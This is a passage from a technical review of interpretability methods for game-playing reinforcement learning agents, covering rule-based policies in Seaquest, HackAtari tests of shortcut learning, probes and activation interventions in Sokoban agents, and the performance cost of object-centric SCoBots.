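### Counting rules in Seaquest

Emunds and colleagues use rule counts to compare their agent, NEXUS, with NUDGE, an earlier agent that chooses its actions using logic rules. In Seaquest, the player has to shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface before the submarine runs out of oxygen. NUDGE plays it with 16 rules, which contain 46 conditions (predicates) in total. One rule has a single condition and moves the submarine up if oxygen is low. Another has four and fires left if an enemy is visible, at the same depth and to the left, and the submarine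 is facing left.

To estimate the work behind a decision, Emunds and colleagues assume that a person reads the rules from top to bottom. If |rᵢ| is the number of conditions in rule i, reaching a decision at rule k takes

C_k = |r₁| + |r₂| + … + |r_k|

checks. This gives 1 check for the first rule, 2 for the second, 6 for the third and 46 for the last. The average over the 16 rules is 377 / 16 = 23.56.

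The symbolic version of NEXUS has only four rules:

1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The four outcomes take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, for an average of 3.

| Policy | Rules | Predicates | Average checks | What the rules choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
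| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 | An action |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 | A skill |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Which skills are allowed |

The figures overstate the difference. For NUDGE, Emunds and colleagues count every condition in each failing rule, but a reader can skip to the next rule at the first false condition. If each failing rule fails at its first condition, the average falls to 10.4 checks. The calculation also treats all 16 rules as equally likely to decide the action, which can't be right if they are read strictly from top to bottom, because two pairs of rules have identical conditions. For example, if an enemy is close, one rule moves the submarine up and the next moves it down, so the reader would never reach the second.

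NUDGE's rules also specify the agent's action more precisely than NEXUS's do. Suppose oxygen is fine, some divers are still missing, and an enemy is close by on the left at the same depth, with the submarine facing it. An auditor reading NUDGE's rules needs six checks to reach "fire left". With NEXUS, three checks lead to "fight", but the auditor doesn't learn whether the submarine will shoot, turn or move. "Close" also depends on a distance threshold that appears elsewhere in the program.

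The neuro-symbolic version has the lowest average, at 2.5 checks, but it is harder to interpret than the symbolic one. If oxygen is low and a diver is available, its rules allow the agent to surface, rescue or fight, and a neural network chooses among them. The average doesn't include the work of understanding that network.

### How NEXUS chooses and learns its skills

Emunds and colleagues compare three ways for NEXUS to select the skill whose neural network takes control at each step. The neural version uses a learned Q-value for each skill, and the symbolic version follows fixed rules. The neuro-symbolic version combines the two:

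n = argmax Q_meta(s, n), over the skills n that the rules allow

a = argmax Q_n(s, a), over all actions a

Q_meta estimates the game reward from using skill n, while Q_n estimates the return from that skill's own reward, such as a reward for rescuing divers. All the skills learn from every step of play, even when another skill is in control. For the Atari games, GPT-4o drafted the skills, their rewards and the symbolic rules from the game manual. The researchers then corrected the drafts, including distance thresholds and the order of the rules.

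The table compares the three versions with PPO and PQN, two deep reinforcement learning methods that received the same object lists. The scores are averages over training runs.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo score | Level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 550 | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
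| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |

Both versions with rules made more progress towards the goals in the game manuals than PPO and PQN did. The additional rewards don't fully explain this, because PQN still performed much worse than NEXUS when Emunds and colleagues gave it the skill rewards, combined in three different ways. NUDGE, which had the long policy in the rule count, also played Seaquest poorly, scoring only 47, although it did well in Kangaroo with 1,522.

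The neuro-symbolic rules determine which skills are allowed, but the agent learns how to choose among them. In a further experiment, Emunds and colleagues replaced this learned choice with a random one, and performance dropped notably in both games. In Seaquest, the unmodified agent used the rescue skill in only 30% of the steps where it was allowed, and the surfacing skill in 70%. So when the rules allow a rescue, an auditor can't tell from them whether the agent will attempt one.

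The symbolic version avoids this problem, but its skills are still opaque. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that their complexity figures cover only the choice of skill, and they leave a user study for future work. They argue that three or four conditions fit comfortably within human working memory. That is plausible, but predicting or correcting an agent takes more than remembering a rule.

### Which audit tasks people have attempted

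People have attempted some version of all four audit tasks, but the tests of prediction come closest to what an auditor would do.

| Audit task | Closest tests with people | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding shortcuts | Towers and colleagues; *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* | Participants chose from a short list of goals or triggers, so they didn't have to suspect a fault themselves |
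| Predicting behaviour | Iyer and colleagues; Anderson and colleagues | No comparison with an object-centric agent |
| Locating a cause | Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues | The cause was in the environment, not in the agent |
| Correcting a fault | *Assessing Policy Updates* | Participants judged updates, but did not diagnose and repair a fault from an explanation |

The Pong shortcut would be a good subject for the missing comparison, since Delfosse and colleagues found it in an agent they had designed. A study could give their tree to people who had never seen the agent, give saliency maps to another group, and count how many in each group notice the shortcut.

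## Whether object-centric agents still learn shortcuts

The SCoBot in Pong learned the shortcut of following the enemy's paddle even though it had named objects and written relations. One game can't show how common this is. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 Atari games using HackAtari, the software that freezes the enemy in Pong. The agents had trained only on the normal games, and they played about 30 altered versions with no further training.

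### Games made easier

Researchers can't rewrite the rules of these games directly because the source code is proprietary, so HackAtari overwrites values in the emulator's memory during play. The first release, by Delfosse and colleagues in 2024, had 50 variations of 16 games. A year later there were more than 224 variations, covering 33 games.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. One variation stops all the cars and moves some to preset positions, which makes crossing trivial. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes. The variation lines the floes up and holds them still. The Kangaroo variation removes the monkeys and coconuts. Other changes are only visual, such as coloring a boxer red in Boxing, or nearly invisible, such as moving the shields in Space Invaders one pixel to the right.

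Earlier tests of this kind mostly made games harder. A lower score on them is weak evidence of shortcuts, because the agent may have understood the original task but found the new one too difficult. Difficulty can't explain a score that falls when the game is made easier.

This argument depends on which game variations count as easier, and Blüml and colleagues judged that by human performance. Of the 160 players recruited online who finished the study, they kept 128 after removing those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation of it for 15. A variation counts as a simplification if people's scores hold steady or rise. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games tested.

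The human comparison is a rough standard. Everyone played the altered version last, after almost half an hour of practice, so some of the improvement may be learning. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' networks were fixed. Only eight or nine people played each game, and the uncertainty range for the easier Frostbite runs from 1,369 to 15,306 points. In Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, the human average fell from 997 to 674, so this change probably isn't a simplification by the study's own definition. Blüml and colleagues do separate "strict simplification" from "no difficulty change" on a poster about the work. Freeway is the most convincing case, since human scores doubled and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

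### What happened to the scores

The table compares two flat agents, PPO and IMPALA, with two object-centric ones. The "object vector" agent receives each object's class, position and bounding box from two consecutive frames and passes them to an ordinary neural network. It has no explicit relations between objects and no readable rules. Each agent's score is the average of the middle half of its results from 30 games.

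| Game and change | PPO (pixels) | IMPALA (pixels) | Object vector | SCoBot | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, floes still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 | 997 → 674 |

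Colour changes sharply lowered the pixel agents' scores but didn't affect the object-centric agents. In River Raid, a change of colours cut PPO's score from 16,186 points to 368, while the SCoBot's stayed at 2,230. This is an advantage of the design, but it's almost guaranteed when the object list comes from the emulator's memory, because recolouring an object doesn't change its coordinates. An extractor that had to find objects on the screen might have missed them after the colour change.

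Changes to the gameplay are a better test, and there the object-centric agents often failed. The object vector agent never got a chicken across the road once the cars stopped. With the frozen enemy in Pong, it dropped from 19 to −20, about as low as random play. The SCoBot went from 16 to 17 in the same test. (The printed uncertainty range for that 17 runs from 15 to −19, presumably a misprint for 19.)

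Blüml and colleagues report that SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, "20%". This is a drop of 0.2 on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1, not a loss of a fifth of the SCoBots' own score. On the same scale, PPO dropped by 1.2, the object vector agent by 0.6 and IMPALA by 0.5. An agent that starts with a low score has less room to fall. For example, an agent that falls from 1.5 to 0.3 loses 1.2, or 80% of its score, while one that falls from 0.3 to 0.1 loses only 0.2, or two thirds of its score. SCoBots started low in many games, including Breakout, where they scored 21 points and PPO scored 391.

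A relative measure is fairer. It compares how far each agent was ahead of random play before and after the change:

change = (S_altered − R_altered) / (S_normal − R_normal) − 1

S is the agent's score and R is random play's score. In Space Invaders with the shields moved three pixels, the SCoBot's change is (266 − 126) / (335 − 138) − 1 = −0.29, a loss of 29%. The next table applies the formula to the published scores for the variations that people also played. It omits Bowling, where random play outscored both IMPALA and the SCoBot even in the normal game.

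| Agent | Games with a loss under 30%, or a gain | Games with a loss over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (pixels) | 1 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| IMPALA (pixels) | 5 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Object vector | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| SCoBot | 9 of 13 | 4 of 13 |

SCoBots still do best, so low starting scores don't fully explain their lead. But their four large losses, in Bank Heist, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, were each at least 85%. Kangaroo is missing from the two object-centric rows because both agents scored 0 in both the normal game and the easy one, which counts as no drop on the absolute scale.

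### What else can lower a score

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, which they describe as choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. The evidence is strong for Pong, but some of the other failures have a different explanation.

In Kangaroo, the pixel agents earned their points by punching monkeys. When the monkeys were removed, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while human scores rose from 460 to 2,431. PPO had learned to do what the game rewarded, and the variation removed that source of points. Similarly, in Seaquest without enemies, an agent has to score by rescuing divers, and PPO, IMPALA and both object-centric agents scored 0. An auditor would want to know about this, but the problem is what the reward encouraged, so replacing one cue with another in the agent's inputs wouldn't fix it. The zeros that stand in for missing objects may also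 mislead SCoBots by indicating that an enemy is on top of the agent when the sea is empty.

Unfamiliar situations can also lower an agent's score. Moving the Space Invaders shields by one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, though PPO was unaffected. It's hard to identify a misleading cue in this case. DQN may have learned a routine that only works when everything is in its usual place.

In Freeway, the agents' scores depended heavily on the version tested. In a second version, whose label suggests that the cars stop at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39, better than in normal play. PPO can therefore cross when nothing moves, so its score of 8 in the first version must be related to where the cars stood. IMPALA showed the reverse pattern, scoring 35 in the first version and 11 in the second. An auditor who ran only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of these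 agents.

Comparisons between agents are also less controlled than they appear in the tables. Blüml and colleagues trained the PPO and object vector agents themselves but took most of the others from public repositories, and they ran IMPALA in different software. They think architecture matters more than the training algorithm, partly because IMPALA, which has a more complex network, still averaged above human level on the variations. According to the paper's main text, every other pixel agent has an older, simpler network, but an appendix describes the PPO agent as having an IMPALA-style image encoder too. If the appendix is right, the encoder can't explain the difference between a drop of 1.2 and one of 0.5.

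It isn't clear whether people had corrected the SCoBots in this comparison. The one in Pong ignored the frozen enemy, as one would expect if a person had already pruned the enemy from its list. The one in Kangaroo scored nothing, although SCoBots with an extra reward for climbing had finished that level every time. Some of the SCoBots' lead may therefore come from human corrections in particular games.

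### A follow-up in 2026

The main follow-up so far, from the same research group, is *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that users can edit the rules directly. HackAtari can only change the contents of the game's memory, which in practice mostly means switching things off. For example, it can stop the monkeys in Kangaroo from appearing, but it can't move the ladders, whereas JAXtari can.

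They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and again tested them on altered versions. Performance fell in most cases, including some where the change made the game simpler or only swapped the pictures of the objects. Agents in the rebuilt Kangaroo and Bank Heist also learned the same shortcuts as in the originals, so the earlier failures probably weren't side effects of altering the memory. These results still cover only Atari games, and no independent group has yet repeated the comparison between SCoBots and flat agents.

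Delfosse and colleagues also interpret performance drops more cautiously. They acknowledge that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous, and they recommend reporting changes to a game's visuals, dynamics and rewards separately. By that standard, the Kangaroo and Boxing results should not have been averaged together.

### Preventing a shortcut and revealing it

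The claim that object-based structure prevents agents from learning shortcuts is easy to confuse with the claim that it lets someone inspecting the agent find them before they cause a failure. The Pong results show that avoiding a shortcut and making it visible can occur separately. IMPALA barely reacted to the frozen enemy, though nobody can read its network. The unpruned SCoBot depended on the enemy, and its decision tree showed that dependence.

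In HackAtari's tests, object-centric designs mostly failed to prevent shortcuts. Giving a network a clean list of objects protected it from changes of colour but little else. SCoBots did better, but the list can't be the reason, because the object vector agent had much the same information about objects. The reason might be SCoBots' written relations, their pruning or their lower level of skill, but we can't tell which from the published scores.

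For an audit, whether an object-centric agent reveals its shortcuts matters more than whether it learns them, but there is much less evidence about this. Blüml and colleagues argue that the only way to expose a shortcut in a black-box network is to alter the game. With a SCoBot, an auditor can also read the rules and try to predict which alterations will break it. In Pong, the designers read the tree first and confirmed the fault afterwards. No one seems to have published a similar attempt for the four games where SCoBots collapsed. The study reports how far the scores fell, but this doesn't show whether someone reading the rules would have predicted it.

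Some of the results were predictable from the agent's list of concepts alone, because the list shows what information the agent lacks. A flat network has no such list. If an agent's inputs don't change when a boxer turns red, its play won't change either. In Ms. Pac-Man, a SCoBot's object list leaves out the maze, as Delfosse and colleagues acknowledged. An agent that gets around a maze it has no description of must have memorised the way, so it should fail in a new one. The SCoBot scored exactly 90 in each of three other mazes, with no spread over 30 games, as if it were repeating the same few moves until it died.

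Frostbite would be a harder and more useful test, because the floes are presumably on the agent's list of objects. If the SCoBot's tree checks how fast a floe is drifting before the player jumps, an auditor should predict that the agent will do worse when the floes stop. If it checks only the distance to the next floe, the agent should cope. The auditor would write down the prediction before anyone ran the altered game, and a second auditor would do the same for the PPO agent using saliency maps. Repeating this over a few dozen variations, with agents and altered games that already exist, would show whether readable rules help auditors predict failures.

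The object vector agent falls in between, since its inputs have names but its network is opaque. An auditor can't read from the network why the agent doesn't cross the road in Freeway, but can test a guess quickly. A stopped car has the same position in both frames the agent receives, which probably never happened in training. Setting the two positions equal for one car at a time, and measuring D for each, would show whether the agent reacts to the lack of movement itself or to the position of a particular car.

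The other check is retraining, which has become fast. In JAXtari, an agent that receives object lists completes 100 million training steps in under 17 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with just under an hour for an agent that learns from pixels. An auditor who suspects that an agent uses a concept as a shortcut can delete the concept, train a new agent and rerun the altered game in the same afternoon.

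## Explaining a flat network from its internal activations

Saliency maps are a weak baseline for judging object-centric designs, because they only relate a flat network's input to its output. An auditor can also study the network's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces. The auditor can record them, change them while the agent plays, or work out from the weights how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. None of these methods requires a redesign, so comparing object-centric designs with them is a harder test of whether built-in structure helps an auditor.

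### Probes and activation interventions

A linear probe is a small formula that an analyst fits to a trained network's activations to predict something with a name. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which uses probes to monitor a robot policy while it works, gives the formula as:

φ(z) = wᵀz + b

Here z is the list of activations at one layer, and the analyst fits w and b to recorded examples without changing the network. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to read driving agents' own plans and their predictions about surrounding vehicles.

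An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information it was trained to predict, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that the network may not use that information. A probe can also rely on the wrong cue. In Pong, a probe for the ball's height could be accurate by using the height of the enemy's paddle instead, so an auditor would have to test it on games where the enemy stands still.

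The auditor tests whether the network uses the information by changing the activations in the direction the probe found and watching the agent's behaviour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes both steps for Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the state of the board from the network's activations, while similar probes failed on an untrained copy. Changing the activations to represent a different board shifted the predicted moves to fit that board.

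### Planned moves in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban well without a built-in planner or model of the rules. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a three-layer convolutional recurrent network. It runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move, and each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

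Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plans square by square. They defined two concepts for each square: the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never", and the rest of the game determines the correct answers. A probe with 32 inputs and five possible answers has only 160 parameters, so it is unlikely to solve the puzzle itself.

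Each probe's score is its F1, which is 1 only if the probe finds every case of an answer and has no false positives. Averaging the published scores over the five answers gives 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's steps, both at the second layer. Probes that received the visible contents of the square instead of the network's activations scored 0.25 and 0.23.

Bush and colleagues then drew the decoded plans as arrows on the board and watched them form. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut it off from another box, and then switched to a longer route. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans matched its later moves more closely with each tick.

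To test whether the plans drive behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one:

g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the memory at one square and w_k is the probe's vector for answer k. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take.

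| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, from the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, from the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, so the result for boxes at layer 1 is fairly weak. The other results are strong evidence that the agent acts on these plans. Similar interventions also let the agent solve levels that it otherwise solved only with extra time to compute.

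These levels were simple by design. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar agent on hard levels from a standard collection. Their intervention raises the probe's score to a chosen value α with the smallest possible change to the activations h:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

If the probe's vector p is (1, 1) and h is (1, 2), the score is 3. Raising the score to 7 changes h to (3, 4).

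| What the probe predicts | F1 | Action changed as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case is generous, since it counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. The "next box" result is the most useful warning for an auditor, because that probe predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's steps, yet editing activations with it rarely changes what the agent does. The network may not use that information, or the intervention may have been too narrow, since Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square at a time and left contradictory information on the others.

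### The algorithm in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), a team with several of the same members, later did not use probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they viewed each of the 32 numbers as a map across the whole board. Such a map is called a channel, and the three layers have 96 in total. The researchers inspected them all by hand and classed 59 as path channels, which hold planned routes. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

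The network updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the values around it. Plan extension kernels lengthen a route by copying a high value to the next square. They extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and weaker ones pass the value to another direction's channel so that the route can turn. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a failed route and erase it. If there are two possible routes for the same box, their channels reduce each other's values until the stronger route remains.

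This account helps with a disagreement between the earlier studies. Bush and colleagues thought the plans came from a search, while the 2024 study found no sign of the agent comparing plans and tentatively doubted that it searched. The weights do contain a comparison, but it can favour the longer route. When researchers started the agent with two partly planned routes, 13 and 7 squares long and each two squares short of completion, it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing, it chose the shorter. The agent therefore usually takes short routes because they are finished first, although its reward penalises every step, and its score alone could not have revealed this.

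The weights also helped explain and repair a failure. The agent often failed on boards much larger than those in training because the planned routes faded with distance. As a simplified example, if each step passes on 80% of a value, about 11% is left after ten steps. Strengthening the weights by a factor of 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 66% after ten steps. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the value grows. In the real network, a factor of 1.2 raised the largest solvable board in one family of zigzag levels from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. On one 40 × 40 level, a factor of 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop. To run the agent on larger boards at all, the researchers had to replace its final layers with a probe that chose the same move as those layers 77.9% of the time.

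Taufeeque and colleagues describe the account as partial. To test how much the agent's play depends on the path channels, they erased the information that channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. Erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by only 10.5%.

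They also edited channels to change the agent's next action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 82.5% for the earlier probe, but the difference is within the margin of error. The improvement was much clearer for the agent's own movements, where the success rate rose from 20.7% with the probe to 53.2% with the channels. The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from channels that pass the chosen action to the output, so it is little evidence about planning.

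The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also can't explain when the agent leaves one box to work on another, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan. But they found similar channels and kernels in four more agents of the same design, so the algorithm is not specific to one training run.

### What the board layout contributed

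The DRC is a flat network in that it has no separate representation for each box, but each part of its memory corresponds to a square of the board, and the same weights apply on every square. An analyst therefore knows roughly where to look for a plan, and can interpret a kernel the same way on every square. A probe for one square needs 160 parameters, compared with 10,240 for a probe that reads a whole layer.

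The agent also used this layout. When Bush and colleagues' box probe also received the eight neighbouring squares, its average score rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so the agent stores most of the information about a planned push on the square itself. The match with the board was less exact in the 2025 study because many channels were shifted by a square or two, which the researchers had to correct for.

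Othello-GPT shows that an analyst can recover the state of a board from a network whose memory isn't laid out like a board. Working out an algorithm from the weights is harder, and the Sokoban explanation relies throughout on the network's grid-shaped memory. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other kinds of network may learn a different algorithm. Neither Sokoban agent had to find boxes in a realistic picture, because one received a symbolic board and the other an image with one coloured pixel per square.

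These analyses were helped by a match between places in the network and places in the world, rather than by a list of objects. That match suits Sokoban, where most of the difficulty lies in routes, but it is less suited to questions about particular boxes. The "next box" probe had little effect on behaviour, and the switch from one box to another is still unexplained. An object-centric agent would at least give an auditor a vector for each box as a starting point, though an imperfect extractor might mix two boxes.

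### Compared with reading a decision tree

| | Decision tree as policy | Probes and interventions | Analysis of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Someone writes the concepts before training; a small tree is then quick to read | 3,000 games to fit the probes, plus specially designed levels | Inspection of 96 channels and the kernels between them |
| Completeness | Every decision, given the concepts | Only the concepts the analyst tests | Most of the route planning, but not the choice of box |
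| Prior concepts | Fixed before training | Guessed by the analyst, then tested | Labels chosen after inspection |

The tree is easily the most complete of the three, but the comparison is uneven because Pong requires much less planning than Sokoban. Analysing weights may also become less laborious, since an automatic method for labelling channels achieved an F1 of 73.7% against hand-assigned labels.

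Probes depend heavily on the analyst's guesses, but they can show that a guess is wrong. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten actions, and rejected the idea because even probes that read a whole layer predicted these actions only slightly better than probes that read the board. But probing can't reveal a concept that nobody has thought of. In Pong, the tree itself drew attention to the distance between the paddles. An analyst with a flat network could get the same hint by probing for every distance on the SCoBot's list and intervening on each, but the list would still come from the structured agent. The Sokoban studies didn't test whether an analyst could find a planted shortcut.

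### Starting from situations instead of concepts

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) ask which starting positions matter to which parts of the network, without choosing a concept first. Their agent is a mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In their main experiment, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of the training games and can be anywhere in the other 60%. The agent first moves up or left at random, then learns to go to the corner, and finally learns to go to the cheese. The middle stage resembles the CoinRun shortcut.

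A susceptibility measures how a component C of the network responds when a starting position s becomes slightly more common:

χ_C(s) = (1/nβ) · ∂E_h[O_C] / ∂h, at h = 0

The number h is the extra weight given to s. O_C measures the regret caused by altering C alone, where regret is the return lost compared with the best policy. E_h averages O_C over many altered versions of the network's weights, favouring those with low regret, and n and β set how strongly. A positive value means that starting from s more often would make C's part of the solution more complex. The underlying theory, from *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), predicts that agents progress from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, as the mouse does.

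When the mouse first learned to reach the cheese from everywhere, its susceptibilities still fell into two clusters, one for the positions from which going to the corner had already worked and one for the rest. Although the mouse's behavior showed no difference between the two groups, Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network handled the first with a simpler routine.

Susceptibilities also identified training positions that help the agent stop using the shortcut. Early in training, when the mouse still ignored the screen, a few positions with the cheese one square from the corner stood out. Without those positions, 67% of training runs ended with a mouse that went to the cheese, compared with 91% normally. Removing the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner left the figure at 89%. A developer could use this result to add more of the helpful positions.

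Elliott and colleagues checked the clusters by pushing the network's activations towards those for a mirrored cheese and measuring how large a push made the mouse turn away. In agents trained with the cheese placed evenly across the grid, the directions that stood out at the last hidden layer were harder to disrupt in 76% of 79 runs. But the method missed other differences. By the end of training, it picked out directions in only 2 of 97 runs, although those it had picked out earlier were still harder to disrupt.

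Each component is also a whole layer or block of layers, so an auditor can't use a susceptibility to identify which cue the agent uses. Estimating one requires measuring the regret of many altered networks, which takes a lot of computation. Elliott and colleagues have tried the method only in this small game, and their theory doesn't cover most environments that involve chance.

### The case for leaving the architecture alone

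In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue that researchers should analyse trained networks directly instead of redesigning them. They consider interpretable designs too rigid for large systems, and say that distillation into simpler models takes a lot of computation and scales poorly. Direct methods also work on agents that already exist, which matters to an outside auditor who can't ask for a new architecture.

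Poupart and colleagues are most persuasive about behaviour that emerges when agents interact. If a team of agents invents its own signals, a designer can't put the right concepts into a bottleneck beforehand. Poupart and colleagues suggest altering messages to learn what they mean, grouping agents by their internal representations, and steering activations to make agents more cooperative.

The paper offers these as proposals and reports no experiments. Poupart and colleagues admit that direct methods can create illusions, often have little predictive power and lack agreed tests. They also count saliency maps as direct methods, so the category includes techniques that vary widely in reliability. The Sokoban results support their position for a single agent whose memory happens to match the board, which is quite different from a team with a private language.

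Probes and activation interventions also work on structured agents, so an auditor can combine the two approaches. In the object vector agent that failed to cross the road in Freeway, for example, an auditor could probe the hidden layers for a signal that a car isn't moving, then suppress that signal and see whether the chicken crosses.

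## The cost in performance and generality

Readable structure only helps an auditor if developers build it in, and few will if it makes their agents much worse. Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots, which choose their actions based on named concepts, with a pixel agent on nine Atari games and concluded that SCoBots did at least as well on all of them.

### SCoBots against a pixel agent

The table shows average scores over three training runs. The pixel agent uses PPO and a small convolutional network designed in 2015. For the guided SCoBots, a person shortened the concept lists and, in some games, added rewards.

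| Game | PPO (pixels) | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 34 | 33 | 33 | 30 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
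| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The scores mostly support the claim. The clearest exception is Boxing. Delfosse and colleagues list it among the games where SCoBots do better, but the guided SCoBot scores 21 points less than PPO. The guided agent's shortened list leaves out past positions, speed and velocity, so it has no information about which way the opponent is moving. A score can also be better than PPO's and still be poor. In Seaquest, the guided SCoBot's human-normalised score is 12% and PPO's is 4%.

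Each agent trained for only 20 million frames, which is one limit on what the comparison can show. A pixel network has to learn to recognise a ball in that time, while a SCoBot receives the ball's position from the first frame. The scores therefore partly measure how fast each agent learns, and longer training might favour the pixel network. Results from other games are more mixed, and SCoBots scored far below PPO in Blüml and colleagues' normal version of Breakout.

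The single baseline is also weak. Delfosse and colleagues ran the main comparison on a recent version of the Atari software, which repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses. On an older version without this randomness, and with rewards clipped during training, the same kind of pixel agent scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. Scores from the two setups aren't directly comparable, but the difference shows how strongly the baseline depends on the settings.

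Reading the object list from the emulator's memory removes the hardest part of the problem. When Grandien and colleagues used a learned extractor instead, SCoBots did much worse in Boxing. Reading from memory also saves time. SCoBots trained in 7.5 hours on average, compared with 10.8 for pixel agents, but the SCoBots' figure doesn't include the time needed to find objects in an image.

Human guidance affects some games much more than others. In Skiing, the unguided SCoBot has the same average as PPO, so the guided version's whole improvement comes from the guidance. The unguided column is therefore the fairer test of the architecture. Without guidance, SCoBot clearly beats PPO in Asterix and Kangaroo and never loses by much. For these nine games, a clean object list probably helps an agent learn quickly.

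Ms. Pac-Man is not among the nine games, and its object list leaves out the maze. Suppose a pellet is 10 pixels to the right of Pac-Man. The agent should move right if the corridor is open, but if a wall is in between, it may have to go left and around. The list of objects and straight-line distances is the same in both cases, so a policy that reads only this list can't choose correctly in both unless it has memorised the maze and uses Pac-Man's position to tell where the walls are. Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding a path-finding method. A concept such as "steps to the nearest pellet" would be readable and useful, but someone has to know that the game needs it.

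### Agents that find their own objects

In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of whether learned slots help. They trained slot extractors on unlabeled images, then trained PPO agents on the slots and compared them with agents that used a single vector for the whole image or a grid of image regions. In simple 2D scenes, the agent was a red circle that had to reach a blue square, push it to a corner, or find the odd one out among several shapes.

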